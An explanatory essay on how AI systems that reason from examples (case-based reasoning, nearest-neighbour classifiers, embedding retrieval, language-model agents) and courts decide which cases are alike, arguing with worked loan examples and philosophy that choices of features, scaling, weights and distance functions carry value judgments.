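# Value judgments in similarity measures: how AI systems that reason from examples decide which cases are alike

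## What is a system that reasons from examples, and where does similarity enter?

A system that reasons from examples decides a new case by finding similar past cases and applying their outcomes to it. Lending software may judge an application by how earlier loans to similar applicants turned out. A search tool may return the stored documents closest to a question, and a judge may settle a dispute the way an earlier court settled a similar one. The system needs a case base, which is a stored set of past cases and their outcomes. It also needs a similarity measure, which is any rule for judging how alike two cases are, whether the result is a number, a ranking or a yes or no.

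The alternative to reasoning from examples is to write a general rule, such as "refuse any loan above five times yearly income". People often turn to examples because they have no such rule. In 1987, the aircraft maker Lockheed began developing a program to help load an oven that hardens aircraft parts. There was no theory of how to load it, only the experience of a few skilled workers. Past loads that had gone well or badly could guide the next one, but somebody still had to decide which past loads were similar to it.

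### The case-based reasoning cycle

Researchers in artificial intelligence call this method case-based reasoning. It grew out of work in the early 1980s by Roger Schank, who studied how a new situation reminds people of an old one. His colleague Janet Kolodner built the first program of the kind, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of a former US Secretary of State. The standard description of the method comes from a survey by Aamodt and Plaza (1994), *Case-Based Reasoning*, who divided it into four steps:

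1. Retrieve the past case or cases most similar to the new one.
2. Reuse what those cases contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal after testing it, in the world or before a teacher.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with future problems.

In one of their examples, a financial consultant facing a difficult credit decision remembers an earlier company in similar trouble and recommends refusing the loan. Researchers still use the scheme. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) lists the same four steps before proposing a variant for language models.

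Similarity matters most in the first step. Before a program can search, someone has to decide which features (recorded properties) of a case to store and compare. Similarity matters again at reuse, because the old case and the new one always differ somewhere. Aamodt and Plaza note that in simple classification, the program treats those differences as irrelevant and copies the old outcome. More elaborate programs adapt the old solution to the new case. Some also adjust their similarity measure as they run, giving more weight to features that led to a useful past case and less to features that led to a useless one.

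Another example in the survey is a physician whose patient reminds him of one he treated two weeks earlier. He reuses the old diagnosis, assuming that important symptoms prompted the memory and not, say, the patient's hair colour, which has no bearing on what to prescribe. He needs relevant similarity, which is likeness in the properties that ought to affect how a case is decided. He knows from his training which properties those are. A program has only the knowledge that its designers and its data put into it, and not always in a form anyone can read. Aamodt and Plaza point out that even programs that compare cases on surface features alone may hold a good deal of knowledge about their subject, implicit in the matching method.

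### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

The simplest program of this family is the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, or kNN. Each past case has a label, which records its outcome, and the program gives a new case the majority label of its k closest past cases. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) illustrates this with a chart that has monthly salary on one axis and an amount of money on the other. Each past case is a point with one of two labels. With k set to 3, one new case gets the label shared by all three of its closest points, and another gets the label shared by two of its three.

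"Closest" needs a formula. The basic one adds up the differences between the new case q and a stored case x, feature by feature:

d(q, x) = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Each δ is the difference between two cases on one feature. For a number such as salary, δ is the gap between the two values after the programmer has rescaled all the values to run from 0 to 1. For a category such as type of job, δ is 0 if the two match and 1 if they do not. Each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. In a common refinement, nearer neighbours get a larger vote, so the formula affects how much each vote counts as well as which neighbours vote.

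Here the similarity measure is written out in full, so anyone with access to the code can see which features count and how much. Cunningham (2008), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Mechanisms for Case-Based Reasoning*, regards this as a merit, since a designer can put knowledge of the field into the choice of features and the definition of each δ. But the formula does not record why each weight was chosen, and changing the weights can be enough to turn an approved loan into a refused one.

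Many such distances are metrics. People use the word loosely for any measurement, but in mathematics a metric is a distance that meets four conditions, which Cunningham sets out for any cases x, y and z:

- It is never negative: d(x, y) ≥ 0.
- It is zero only between identical points: d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x = y.
- It is symmetric: d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- It obeys the triangle inequality: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

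A kNN classifier can run on a measure that breaks these conditions, but meeting them can make it faster, because some search methods use the triangle inequality to skip most of the comparisons. Meeting them doesn't show that a distance compares the right things, since a distance computed from hair colour and shoe size can satisfy all four. The "identical points" in the second condition are identical records, so two applicants with the same salary and the same amount are one point on a chart of salary and amount, however much their lives differ.

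### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Letters, contracts and photographs do not arrive as a table of features. The usual way to compare them is to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers, produced by a trained model, that stands for a text, image or case. The model that does this is an encoder. According to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for software developers, the company's smaller current encoder turns a text into 1,536 numbers and its larger one into 3,072. No single number has a plain meaning such as "salary". Retrieval then means picking the stored items that score as most similar to a query, and the usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

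cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where the length ‖a‖ is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The score runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Because dividing by the lengths removes their effect, a long document and a short one can score 1 if their lists point in the same direction.

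Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a distance that works for retrieval but isn't a metric, because the distance between two points can be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. For example, with arrows at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from the first to the last is 1, but the middle arrow is only about 0.29 from each of the others.

The choice of encoder, which turns texts into vectors, can matter far more than the formula used to compare them. OpenAI recommends cosine similarity but adds that the choice of distance function "typically doesn't matter much". This is true of its own embeddings, which all have length 1, so ordinary straight-line distance would rank the results identically. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable by a vote among each review's nearest neighbours.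 With a general-purpose encoder, the vote was right 50.20% of the time, which is about chance. With the same case base and an encoder of the same design that had been trained further on reviews labelled by sentiment, it was right 92.46% of the time. Two reviews can share a film, a genre and a vocabulary and still reach opposite verdicts, and closeness under the general encoder evidently had little to do with the verdict.

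Some suppliers now let developers specify the purpose of a comparison. Google's developer guide *Embeddings* tells them to name a task, such as classification, clustering or search, so that the embeddings suit "the intended relationships". Google Cloud's *Choose an embeddings task type* explains that a question and its answer are not similar in meaning, so ordinary embeddings will not reliably place them close together. The same two texts can therefore be close for one purpose and far apart for another. The developer names the purpose, but the model's training determines which texts are close for that purpose.

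Training can also leave similarity scores partly arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models of the sort that recommend films from what people have watched. With one common training method, you can stretch any dimension of the users' embeddings and shrink the same dimension of the films' embeddings to match without changing any prediction, but the cosine similarities change. In the extreme case, one such rescaling gives every film a similarity of zero to every other film. A second training method does not allow this rescaling, though whether its scores are the best ones remains open. The proof covers only linear models; Steck and colleagues expect the problem to be as bad or worse in deep networks, but they do not show it. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026)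 offers a simple check for whether cosine similarity is reliable with a given encoder.

### A language model shown past cases

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can also work from examples. A retrieval program finds similar past cases and adds them to the prompt, the text the model responds to. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They embedded the new question, found its nearest neighbours among questions with known answers, and placed those neighbours and their answers before the new question in the prompt.

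On the film reviews, GPT-3 averaged 87.95% with randomly picked examples and reached 91.99% with neighbours from the general-purpose encoder. A vote among that encoder's neighbours had done no better than chance, so GPT-3 was not just counting their labels. This makes it harder to locate the similarity judgment. The retrieval score determines which cases reach the prompt, and an engineer can inspect it. But nobody specified how the model then relates those cases to the new one, which depends on its trained parameters.

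The same arrangement now appears in agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as web search. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, gave an agent a growing store of cases, each made up of a task, the plan the agent followed and whether the plan worked. They describe its behaviour with one equation:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, given its memory M. On the right, μ is the probability of retrieving a particular past case c, and p is the probability that the language model chooses a after reading c. The sum runs over all the cases in memory. Similarity enters the equation explicitly through μ.

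In the basic version of Memento, μ is cosine similarity. The program embeds the description of the new task, compares it with the descriptions of old tasks, and passes on the closest few, including failures. Zhou and colleagues state the underlying assumption that similar problems should have similar solutions. In a second version, they replaced the cosine score with a small neural network trained on records of success and failure to predict whether a given past case will help. "Similar" then means "likely to help the agent succeed". Someone still has to define success, even though nobody has to write the similarity measure by hand. Other researchers have started to use language models to assess similarity, as *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use* (2026) mentions in its survey of the field.

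### A court following precedent

Courts reasoned from cases long before computers did. A precedent is a past decision used as a reason to decide a later case the same way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes this process in deliberately simplified form. A judge has a new case, such as a claim by someone who slipped and fell. She identifies the legal issues, checks statutes and constitutions, and then searches earlier decisions for a pattern she can extend to the new facts. She gives her reasons, and her decision becomes a precedent for later judges.

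All four steps are recognisable here, with the large difference that precedent is binding in common-law countries such as England and the United States. A judge may have to follow a decision she thinks was wrong unless she can distinguish it by pointing to a relevant difference between the two cases. The outcome can therefore depend on whether the cases count as alike.

Courts have no table of weights for deciding which cases are alike. Part of the measure is written in opinions, where judges explain which facts mattered, and part is the judge's trained sense of what matters. Legal theorists disagree about how far past decisions alone can settle the question. Caputo observes that several rules may fit the precedents equally well, and that the judge then chooses among them by considerations such as justice, equity, policy or principle. He sees the same structure in language models, with training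 data in place of precedent. However, a judge normally has to give a signed reason for treating two cases as alike, whereas a cosine score comes without one.

### Judgments of fact and judgments of value

Suppose two people apply to a bank for the same loan. Whether they earn the same amount is a question of fact that the bank can settle by checking their payslips. But deciding whether earnings should count requires a value judgment, which is a judgment about what ought to count or what matters more.

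Factual claims and value judgments are easy to confuse. A banker might say that earnings should count because people who earn more are more likely to repay. That reason is a factual claim, which the bank can test against its records. But the banker's conclusion also depends on the value judgment that loans should go to the people most likely to repay them. Most lenders accept this, though a public fund set up to help struggling families might not. Someone can also accept that an applicant's postcode predicts repayment and still think it wrong to refuse a loan because of it.

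A similarity measure contains both judgments of fact and judgments of value, without showing which are which. The figures in a salary column are facts, but including that column and giving it twice the weight of the one beside it reflects somebody's view of what matters, or a default that nobody examined. We can therefore ask of any system that reasons from examples who decided what counts as alike, and on what grounds.

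## Can a measure of similarity be free of values?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that we say almost nothing when we call two things similar unless we name the respects in which they are similar. On this view, a program cannot measure how alike two cases are the way a scale measures weight, because someone must first decide which respects count.

### Goodman's argument

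In one of Goodman's examples, a bystander at an airport check-in desk may group the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and a passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going. In another, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and a third holds water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. Most people would group the two colourless liquids together, but a thirsty person needs to group the two glasses of water.

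Goodman considered the obvious ways to define similarity without specifying the respects in which things are similar. If sharing one property is enough, everything is similar to everything, and if things must share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else. Comparing how many properties each pair shares doesn't help either, because Goodman showed that every pair shares the same number when all properties are counted. Counting only the important properties can work, but he called importance "a highly volatile matter" that changes with the context and with people's interests.

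Naming the respect in which two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" redundant. If two applicants are said to be similar in earning £30,000, this means only that both earn £30,000. Goodman did not want people to stop using the word. In ordinary conversation, context usually makes clear which respects the speaker means. Legal theorists have likewise argued that "treat equals equally" is empty until someone says who is equal.

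The argument also applies to prediction. Most systems that reason from examples are built to predict, and they assume that new cases will turn out like similar old ones. Goodman granted that the future will be like the past, because it will be like the past in some way whatever happens. Suppose five past borrowers all repaid their loans, and all five had jobs and lived north of the river. A sixth applicant has a job but lives south of the river. The bank cannot tell from the five records alone whether to judge his similarity to those borrowers by employment or by location.

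### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969, Satosi Watanabe published a short proof of the counterintuitive claim that every pair of things shares the same number of properties. The result is known as the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, a duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans.

The proof treats a property as a class of things, so that the property of being employed becomes the class of everyone who is employed. Take three loan applicants, Ann, Ben and Cara. Each of them is either in a given class or out of it, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible classes:

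- the class with nobody in it
- Ann alone, Ben alone, and Cara alone
- Ann and Ben, Ann and Cara, and Ben and Cara
- all three

Ann and Ben appear together in exactly two of these classes, the one with just the two of them and the one with all three people. Ann and Cara also share two classes, and so do Ben and Cara. If every class counts equally, all three pairs are equally alike.

The same reasoning works for any number of things. With n things there are 2ⁿ classes. A class that contains two particular things can include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such classes. With ten applicants there are 1,024 classes, and any two applicants share 256 of them. Counting differences doesn't distinguish between pairs either, because for any pair, exactly half of all the classes contain one member without the other. Goodman gives the same count of shared properties, although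 his total is 2ⁿ − 1 because he leaves out the empty class.

It is natural to object that most of these classes aren't real properties. "Ann and Cara but not Ben" looks like an arbitrary list. But the same thing can happen with features that a bank might actually record:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has savings | yes | yes | no |
| Has a job | yes | no | no |
| Has both or neither | yes | no | yes |

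On the first two rows, Ann matches Ben once and never matches Cara, so Ben looks more similar to her than Cara does. The third row follows from the first two, so the bank learns nothing new from it. Yet once we include it, every pair matches exactly once, so all three applicants are equally alike.

Any sensible bank would leave the third row out, but it needs a reason. It might find that the row does not help predict who repays, which is a question of fact. Or it might think that applicants should not lose a loan over such an odd combination, which is a value judgment. The theorem does not support either reason over the other. It proves that a similarity measure has to favour some properties over others, but not that all ways of favouring them are equally good. To conclude that, we would have to assume that every class deserves the same weight, which is also a choice of weights and is useless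 for making decisions.

### Tversky's contrast model

Psychologists wanted to know which weights people actually use. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed a formula, which he called the contrast model, for how similar an object a seems to an object b:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the sets of features that a person attributes to objects a and b. The features they share, A ∩ B, raise the similarity score. The features that only a has, A − B, and those that only b has, B − A, lower it. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are the weights given to these three sets, in that order.

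Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one pair of applicants shares four features, and each applicant has three that the other lacks. A second pair shares one feature, and each has one that the other lacks. For simplicity, let f count features. If only shared features matter (θ = 1, α = β = 0), the scores are 4 and 1, and the first pair is more alike. If only differences matter (θ = 0, α = β = 1), the scores are −6 and −2, and the second pair is more alike.

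Tversky asked 30 people which pair of countries was more similar, West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, and asked another 30 which pair was more different. In the first group, 67% chose the Germanys as more similar, and in the second, 70% chose them as more different. He thought this happened because people knew more about the Germanys, both what they shared and what they didn't, and gave more weight to shared features when the question was about similarity than when it was about difference.

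Tversky's results also conflict with the idea that similarity works like distance. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea, although a metric must have the same value in both directions. The contrast model allows this because its weights α and β can differ. But Tversky offered the model as a description of how people judge similarity, not as a guide to how they should.

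The formula also needs a list of features. Tversky acknowledged that people first pick out a limited list of relevant features from everything they know about an object, and the model takes that list as given. Shanon, in *On the similarity of features* (1988), objected that people identify features by judging similarities, so nobody can draw up the list in advance and independently of context. A designer who uses the contrast model therefore still faces Goodman's question of which respects to compare.

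### The Austria experiment

Tversky thought a feature's prominence also depends on what else people are looking at. To test this, he asked two groups of 35 people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. The groups' lists were the same except that one included Poland and the other Norway.

| Third country on the list | Chose Sweden | Chose the third country | Chose Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
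| Poland | 49% | 15% | 36% |
| Norway | 14% | 26% | 60% |

More people chose Sweden than Hungary as the country most similar to Austria when the list included Poland, but far more chose Hungary than Sweden when it included Norway instead. Tversky proposed that people sort the countries into groups and then give more weight to whatever separates the groups. Poland and Hungary were both communist at the time, so people who saw the first list paid more attention to politics and grouped Austria with Sweden. The second list drew attention to geography because Norway and Sweden are both Scandinavian, and people grouped Austria with Hungary. Tversky ran the experiment with 20 such pairs of lists, and the average shift in the expected direction was 9 percentage points, far smaller than in the Austria example.

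Vote splitting is a more mundane explanation for at least part of the change. People who think Austria is more like the Nordic countries have one option on the first list and two on the second, so Sweden will lose votes to Norway even if nobody has changed their mind about Austria. Sweden's 49% on the first list should be compared with the 40% that Sweden and Norway received together on the second. In groups of 35, that is a difference of about three people.

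*Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) tested this with larger groups. Evers and Lakens repeated the country experiment with 198 people in the Netherlands and 201 American online workers, and ran two similar studies with drawings of faces. Overall, they found the same pattern as Tversky, but weaker. They then asked people to rank all three options. Someone who ranks Norway first must still rank Sweden above or below Hungary, so splitting the vote no longer matters. Tversky had reported that rankings gave him similar results. In these studies, however, the effect fell to about one percentage point in each of the two country studies, in opposite directions, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero across all four studies. One of the face studies still showed it clearly, and Evers and Lakens could not say why.

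The Austria figures are therefore weak evidence that the other options change how similar two countries seem. In *Similarity in context*, Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) found other evidence that similarity judgments depend on the comparison at hand. In some cases, people judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No fixed score can reproduce that pattern, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

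### Does the act of comparing fix the respects?

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, took Goodman's argument seriously because psychologists could hardly use similarity to explain anything else if people's judgments of it were arbitrary. They agreed that similarity is flexible. People rate a snake and a raccoon as much more similar when the context is pets than when no context is given. Beginners in physics group problems by surface features, while experts group them by underlying principles. But Medin and colleagues held that these changes are systematic, and that the process of comparing two things does much to determine the respects in which they seem similar.

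When someone compares two countries, what she knows about one may guide what she looks for in the other. A person comparing England with the United States recalls only a small part of what she knows about either country. If she thinks of England's football team, she may then remember that the United States has also played in the World Cup, which she would not have thought of otherwise.

Anyone comparing two things also has to decide which parts correspond. Suppose one man wears a black and white striped shirt with red and green checked trousers, and another wears a black and white checked shirt with red and green striped trousers. Matching the two shirts pairs garments with the same colours but different patterns, while matching the two striped garments pairs the same pattern in different colours. Medin and colleagues proposed that people look for a consistent overall matching, and that this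 matching determines which features count as shared.

They also thought Goodman had overlooked that most comparisons combine many properties. They pointed out that in research on how people sort things into categories, the evidence favours multiplying the effects of matches and mismatches over adding them. When the effects multiply, one serious mismatch can make two cases count as dissimilar however many other features match, whereas when they add, enough small matches can make up for it. Two designers who agreed on every feature could still rank the same cases differently if one multiplied the effects and the other added them.

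This is a good reply to the charge that human similarity judgments are arbitrary. It is less help in deciding which similarities ought to count, since a loan officer might systematically compare applicants by their accents. The reply also does not carry over easily to the cosine scores in the previous section, because the encoder usually embeds each text separately, so the second text cannot affect how the first is represented.

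### Similarity tested by prediction

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that a standard of similarity is partly innate. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, without being taught that the ellipse is more similar to the circle. Quine thought that without some innate standard no creature could form a habit, since "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different". The ugly duckling theorem describes that situation, but animals evidently are not in it.

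An innate standard of similarity could still be a bad one. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine suggests that natural selection produced our sense of similarity, to the extent that it fits nature's regularities and lets us predict things reasonably well. People then revise it as they grow up, and science revises it further, until what counts as similar depends on tested theories rather than on how things look.

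One way to choose between similarity measures without asking what ought to matter is to keep the one that predicts better. Liu and colleagues, for example, could tell which of their two encoders suited film reviews by checking which one's nearest neighbours better predicted the reviews' verdicts.

But a measure can only be good at predicting something in particular. The encoder that predicted verdicts well might be poor at finding films in the same genre. A sense of similarity that helped our ancestors find food was never tested on loan applications. Quine explains how experience can correct a similarity measure, but someone must first decide what the measure should predict.

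### Johnson's argument that algorithms are value-laden

Everyone in this debate agrees that data alone cannot determine a similarity measure. The claim that whoever chooses one makes a value judgment goes further. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a general version of this claim for programs that learn from data. She argues that there are strong reasons to think that even an ideal engineer, free of commercial pressure and personal prejudice, could not build a value-free algorithm for real-world use.

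She starts from what philosophers call underdetermination, which means that any finite set of evidence fits many different conclusions. A program that goes beyond its evidence therefore needs assumptions that the evidence does not supply. She notes that assuming the future will be like the past is not enough, because one thing can be like another in any number of ways. A nearest-neighbour classifier is a clear example, since it cannot predict anything until someone has chosen how to measure the distance between cases.

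Philosophers of science who take a traditional view accept this but allow only epistemic assumptions, meaning those that serve the search for truth. The usual examples are accuracy, consistency, simplicity and breadth. Johnson draws on feminist philosophers of science, especially Helen Longino, to argue that we can't cleanly separate these from social and political values. She says the reason to prefer simplicity to some rival virtue will usually depend on what the program is for and where people will use it, which are partly social questions.

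Johnson also argues that a seemingly epistemic virtue, such as simplicity, can bring social values with it. In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the sleeping drug Ambien at the same recommended dose for men and women. The researchers who ran the clinical trials had ignored average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough in their systems the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson attributes the error to the trial researchers' pursuit of simplicity in a society that treats men as the standard case.

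We could also describe this as a mistake about similarity, since the researchers treated male and female patients as alike in a way they are not. But the difference was a fact about metabolism, and better measurements revealed it. Social values may well explain why nobody looked for it sooner. The example is weaker evidence that a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have needed such values, because accuracy alone was reason enough to look.

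Johnson's other argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion from limited evidence. If a program that detects human shapes is used to switch on office lights, 75% accuracy is annoying but tolerable. The program should be nearly perfect if it is used to stop a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. Deciding how accurate it must be is an ethical question because the answer depends on how bad its mistakes would be.

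Her main case is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 of its scores and found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers later proved that a program cannot in general have the same accuracy, the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of missed reoffenders for two groups. Somebody has to decide which of these matters most, and more data will not settle that question.

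One defence is that the program only reports a probability and leaves the decision to the judge. The same defence could be made of a retrieval tool, which only ranks past cases by similarity. Johnson takes the point seriously but cites research in which risk scores influenced judges' rulings.

### Sterkenburg's reply

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), accepts that value judgments are unavoidable in practice but thinks some arguments reach this conclusion too quickly, because a choice that the data do not settle can still be made for an epistemic reason.

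In an example adapted from the philosopher John Norton, a chemist finds that a sample of a salt has a certain crystal form and concludes that all samples of the salt have it. One sample cannot prove this, so she also relies on the belief that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. She holds this belief because she thinks it is true of crystals, and her social aims need not influence it. She therefore has a factual reason to treat two samples of the same salt as alike in their crystal form.

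Some philosophers ask the more basic question of what could justify any such belief, since every reason drawn from experience already assumes that experience is a guide. Sterkenburg replies that if this doubt defeats epistemic reasons, it defeats ethical and political ones too. If those could justify the belief, they would solve the problem of induction, which has been open since David Hume.

Sterkenburg makes a related point about the no-free-lunch theorems, mathematical results showing that no learning method does well in every possible situation. The philosopher Ravit Dotan has used them to argue that non-epistemic values must help decide between theories. The original theorem gives every possible situation equal weight. Sterkenburg objects that this amounts to assuming a world in which nothing can be learned, though he adds that other versions avoid this assumption and still show that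 a learner needs some assumptions. Like the ugly duckling theorem, the no-free-lunch theorems don't show that one assumption is as good as another. An engineer can choose assumptions she has reason to think are true of her problem.

His main example is a program from 1989 that reads handwritten digits. Yann LeCun and his colleagues designed its neural network around what they knew about shapes. A detail that helps identify a digit in one part of an image is likely to help elsewhere in the image, and a digit that has moved slightly is still the same digit. These assumptions make some images count as alike and others not, and they are based on facts about handwriting.

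Other choices in the same program had no such backing. The team needed a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the program's answers are during training. Counting the mistakes would not work with their training method, so they used the squared size of the errors, which is mathematically convenient. They also had to pick starting values for the network. Sterkenburg calls such choices "epistemically unforced", because the aim of finding the truth does not determine which option to pick. He leaves open whether practical convenience belongs with the ethical and social values that Johnson has in mind. He also concedes that he examines only a narrow part of the process, and that choices about the learning method are hard to separate from choices about its purpose. He acknowledges that he does not try to answer the argument from inductive risk, which philosophers generally consider the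 strongest.

### Which choices require a value judgment

Underdetermination alone does not turn the choice of a similarity measure into a value judgment. Suppose a bank has decided that two applicants are similar if they are about equally likely to repay. Whether salary should then count twice as much as savings is a question of fact, even if the answer is uncertain. The bank can try both versions on old loans to see which predicts repayment better.

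Two sets of weights can predict repayment equally well and still refuse different people, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. An engineer who keeps the faster set has probably not thought about who ought to get a loan. But some people who would have got loans under the slower set are now refused to save computing time, and accepting this without checking who they are treats it as unimportant which people are refused.

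Inductive risk applies to a similarity measure less directly than to a final decision. A bank that considers it worse to refuse a good borrower than to accept a bad one can require four of an applicant's five nearest neighbours to have defaulted before it refuses her. This rule affects the decision but not which neighbours she has. But if an engineer adjusts the measure's weights to avoid the worse mistake, the judgment about which mistake is worse becomes part of the measure, and people who look only at the weights won't see it.

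Johnson's conclusion is hardest to reject for choices made before any test of accuracy. Someone has to decide that the bank should predict repayment. Someone also has to decide whether to use postcodes, and better prediction can't settle that, because critics may already accept that postcodes predict repayment.

How far accurate predictions can justify a similarity measure therefore depends on the kind of outcome the past cases record. With handwritten digits, the right answer is the digit the writer meant, so a measure that groups the images wrongly will produce errors. Whether a borrower repaid a loan is also a fact, but deciding who should receive one requires a value judgment. A court ruling is itself a judgment about what ought to happen, so a measure can predict rulings very well and still group cases by something the judges should have ignored.

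## Which design choices decide which cases count as alike?

Suppose a bank decides loans with a nearest-neighbour classifier that finds the single most similar past case and copies its outcome. The bank has two past cases on file when a new applicant arrives:

| | Yearly income | Months since last missed payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New applicant | £40,000 | 12 | to be decided |
| Case A | £41,000 | 36 | approved |
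| Case B | £52,000 | 14 | refused |

The loan applicant is close to A in income and to B in payment history. Whether she gets the loan depends on choices someone made while building the program, and several of them look purely technical.

### What the bank records

The table has two columns of facts, so the program compares applicants on two things. If she missed her payment because she was in hospital, that cannot affect the result. Adding a column also changes which applicants count as alike. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists marital status, gender, age and address among the common inputs to loan programs, along with income and credit history. Once marital status is a column with some weight, two married applicants count as more alike than a married one and a single one, even if nobody at the bank decided that marriage should affect a loan.

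A column may also measure something other than what its heading suggests. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a program in Allegheny County, in the United States, that helps officials judge which children are at risk of abuse. One of its inputs is calls to a child abuse hotline, and callers report non-white families at a much higher rate than white ones. Two families that treat their children equally well can therefore differ on this input because callers reported one more often than the other.

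Cunningham distinguishes internal descriptions of a case from external ones. An internal description of a film lists its genre, director and length, while an external one lists viewers' ratings, so two films are alike if the same people liked them. A bank that records how other lenders have scored an applicant is using an external description, so its comparisons reflect whatever those lenders cared about.

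### Units, scaling and weights

The most familiar distance is the Euclidean or straight-line distance, which squares the difference on each feature, adds up the squares and takes the square root. With income in thousands of pounds, the distances from the new applicant are:

to A: √((41 − 40)² + (36 − 12)²) = √577 ≈ 24.0

to B: √((52 − 40)² + (14 − 12)²) = √148 ≈ 12.2

B is closer, so the bank refuses her. If a programmer stores the same incomes in hundreds of pounds instead of thousands, the income differences become 10 and 120, the distances become 26.0 and 120.0, and the bank approves her. Nobody's circumstances have changed, but each pound now counts for ten times as much relative to each month.

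Programmers usually deal with this by scaling the features first. *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning* (Pinheiro, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes scaling as an attempt to give all features the same weight. A common method divides each difference by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how widely its values are spread. Suppose the standard deviations in the bank's files are £12,000 and 24 months. The applicant then differs from A by one twelfth of a standard deviation in income and one standard deviation in payment history. These differences are reversed for B, so A and B are equally close to the applicant.

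| How the bank measures distance | To A | To B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in thousands | 24.0 | 12.2 | refuse |
| Income in hundreds | 26.0 | 120.0 | approve |
| Divided by standard deviations | 1.003 | 1.003 | tie |
| The same, with income weighted double | 1.007 | 1.417 | approve |
| The same, with payment history weighted double | 1.417 | 1.007 | refuse |

The last two rows multiply one of the squared differences by 2. She gets the loan if income has any extra weight and is refused if payment history does. The bank's choice of weights therefore decides whether it judges her more by what she can afford or by what she has done. Past loans may show which is the better guide to repayment, but if the data is unscaled, the unit of currency determines the weights regardless of that evidence.

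Giving features "the same weight" also means different things under different scaling methods. Pinheiro and colleagues compared 12 such methods and observed that most earlier studies of scaling do not explain why they chose their techniques. One of the 12, Pareto scaling, divides each feature by the square root of its standard deviation. In this example, that gives distances of 4.9 to A and 3.5 to B, so B is closer and the bank refuses.

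Rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1, between the lowest and highest values on file, makes one person's result depend on who else is on file. Suppose the bank's stored incomes run from £20,000 to £60,000 and the months from 0 to 120. The applicant is then 0.20 from A and 0.30 from B, and the bank approves her. If the bank adds one past borrower who earned £260,000, all other income differences shrink to a sixth. B is then only 0.05 away, closer than A, and the bank refuses her.

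### The distance function

Even with the features and weights settled, there are several ways to combine the differences. Cunningham and Delany describe a family called Minkowski distances, which raise each difference to a power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. The Euclidean distance has p = 2, and p = 1 simply adds the differences. Compare a past case that differs from the applicant by 4 on one feature and 0 on another with a case that differs by 3 on both:

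| Power p | Differs by 4 and 0 | Differs by 3 and 3 | Nearer case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 and 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.24 | 4 and 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.78 | 3 and 3 |

The power p in the distance formula determines whether one large difference between two people counts for more than two moderate differences. A judge or loan officer might have a view about that, but probably nobody asked them when choosing p.

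Cosine similarity would be a strange choice for this bank, since it compares only the proportions between features. Someone who earns £400,000 and last missed a payment ten years ago has ten times the applicant's income and has gone ten times as long since missing a payment. The proportions are the same, so the two get a similarity score of 1, the highest possible.

The basic formula counts any two different jobs as differing by 1, so a nurse is as far from a doctor as from a farmer. Cunningham describes an alternative that arranges the values in a tree and counts the steps between them. The person who draws the tree then decides which jobs are alike. A branch for health care moves nurses closer to doctors, while branches for public and private employment might move them closer to police officers.

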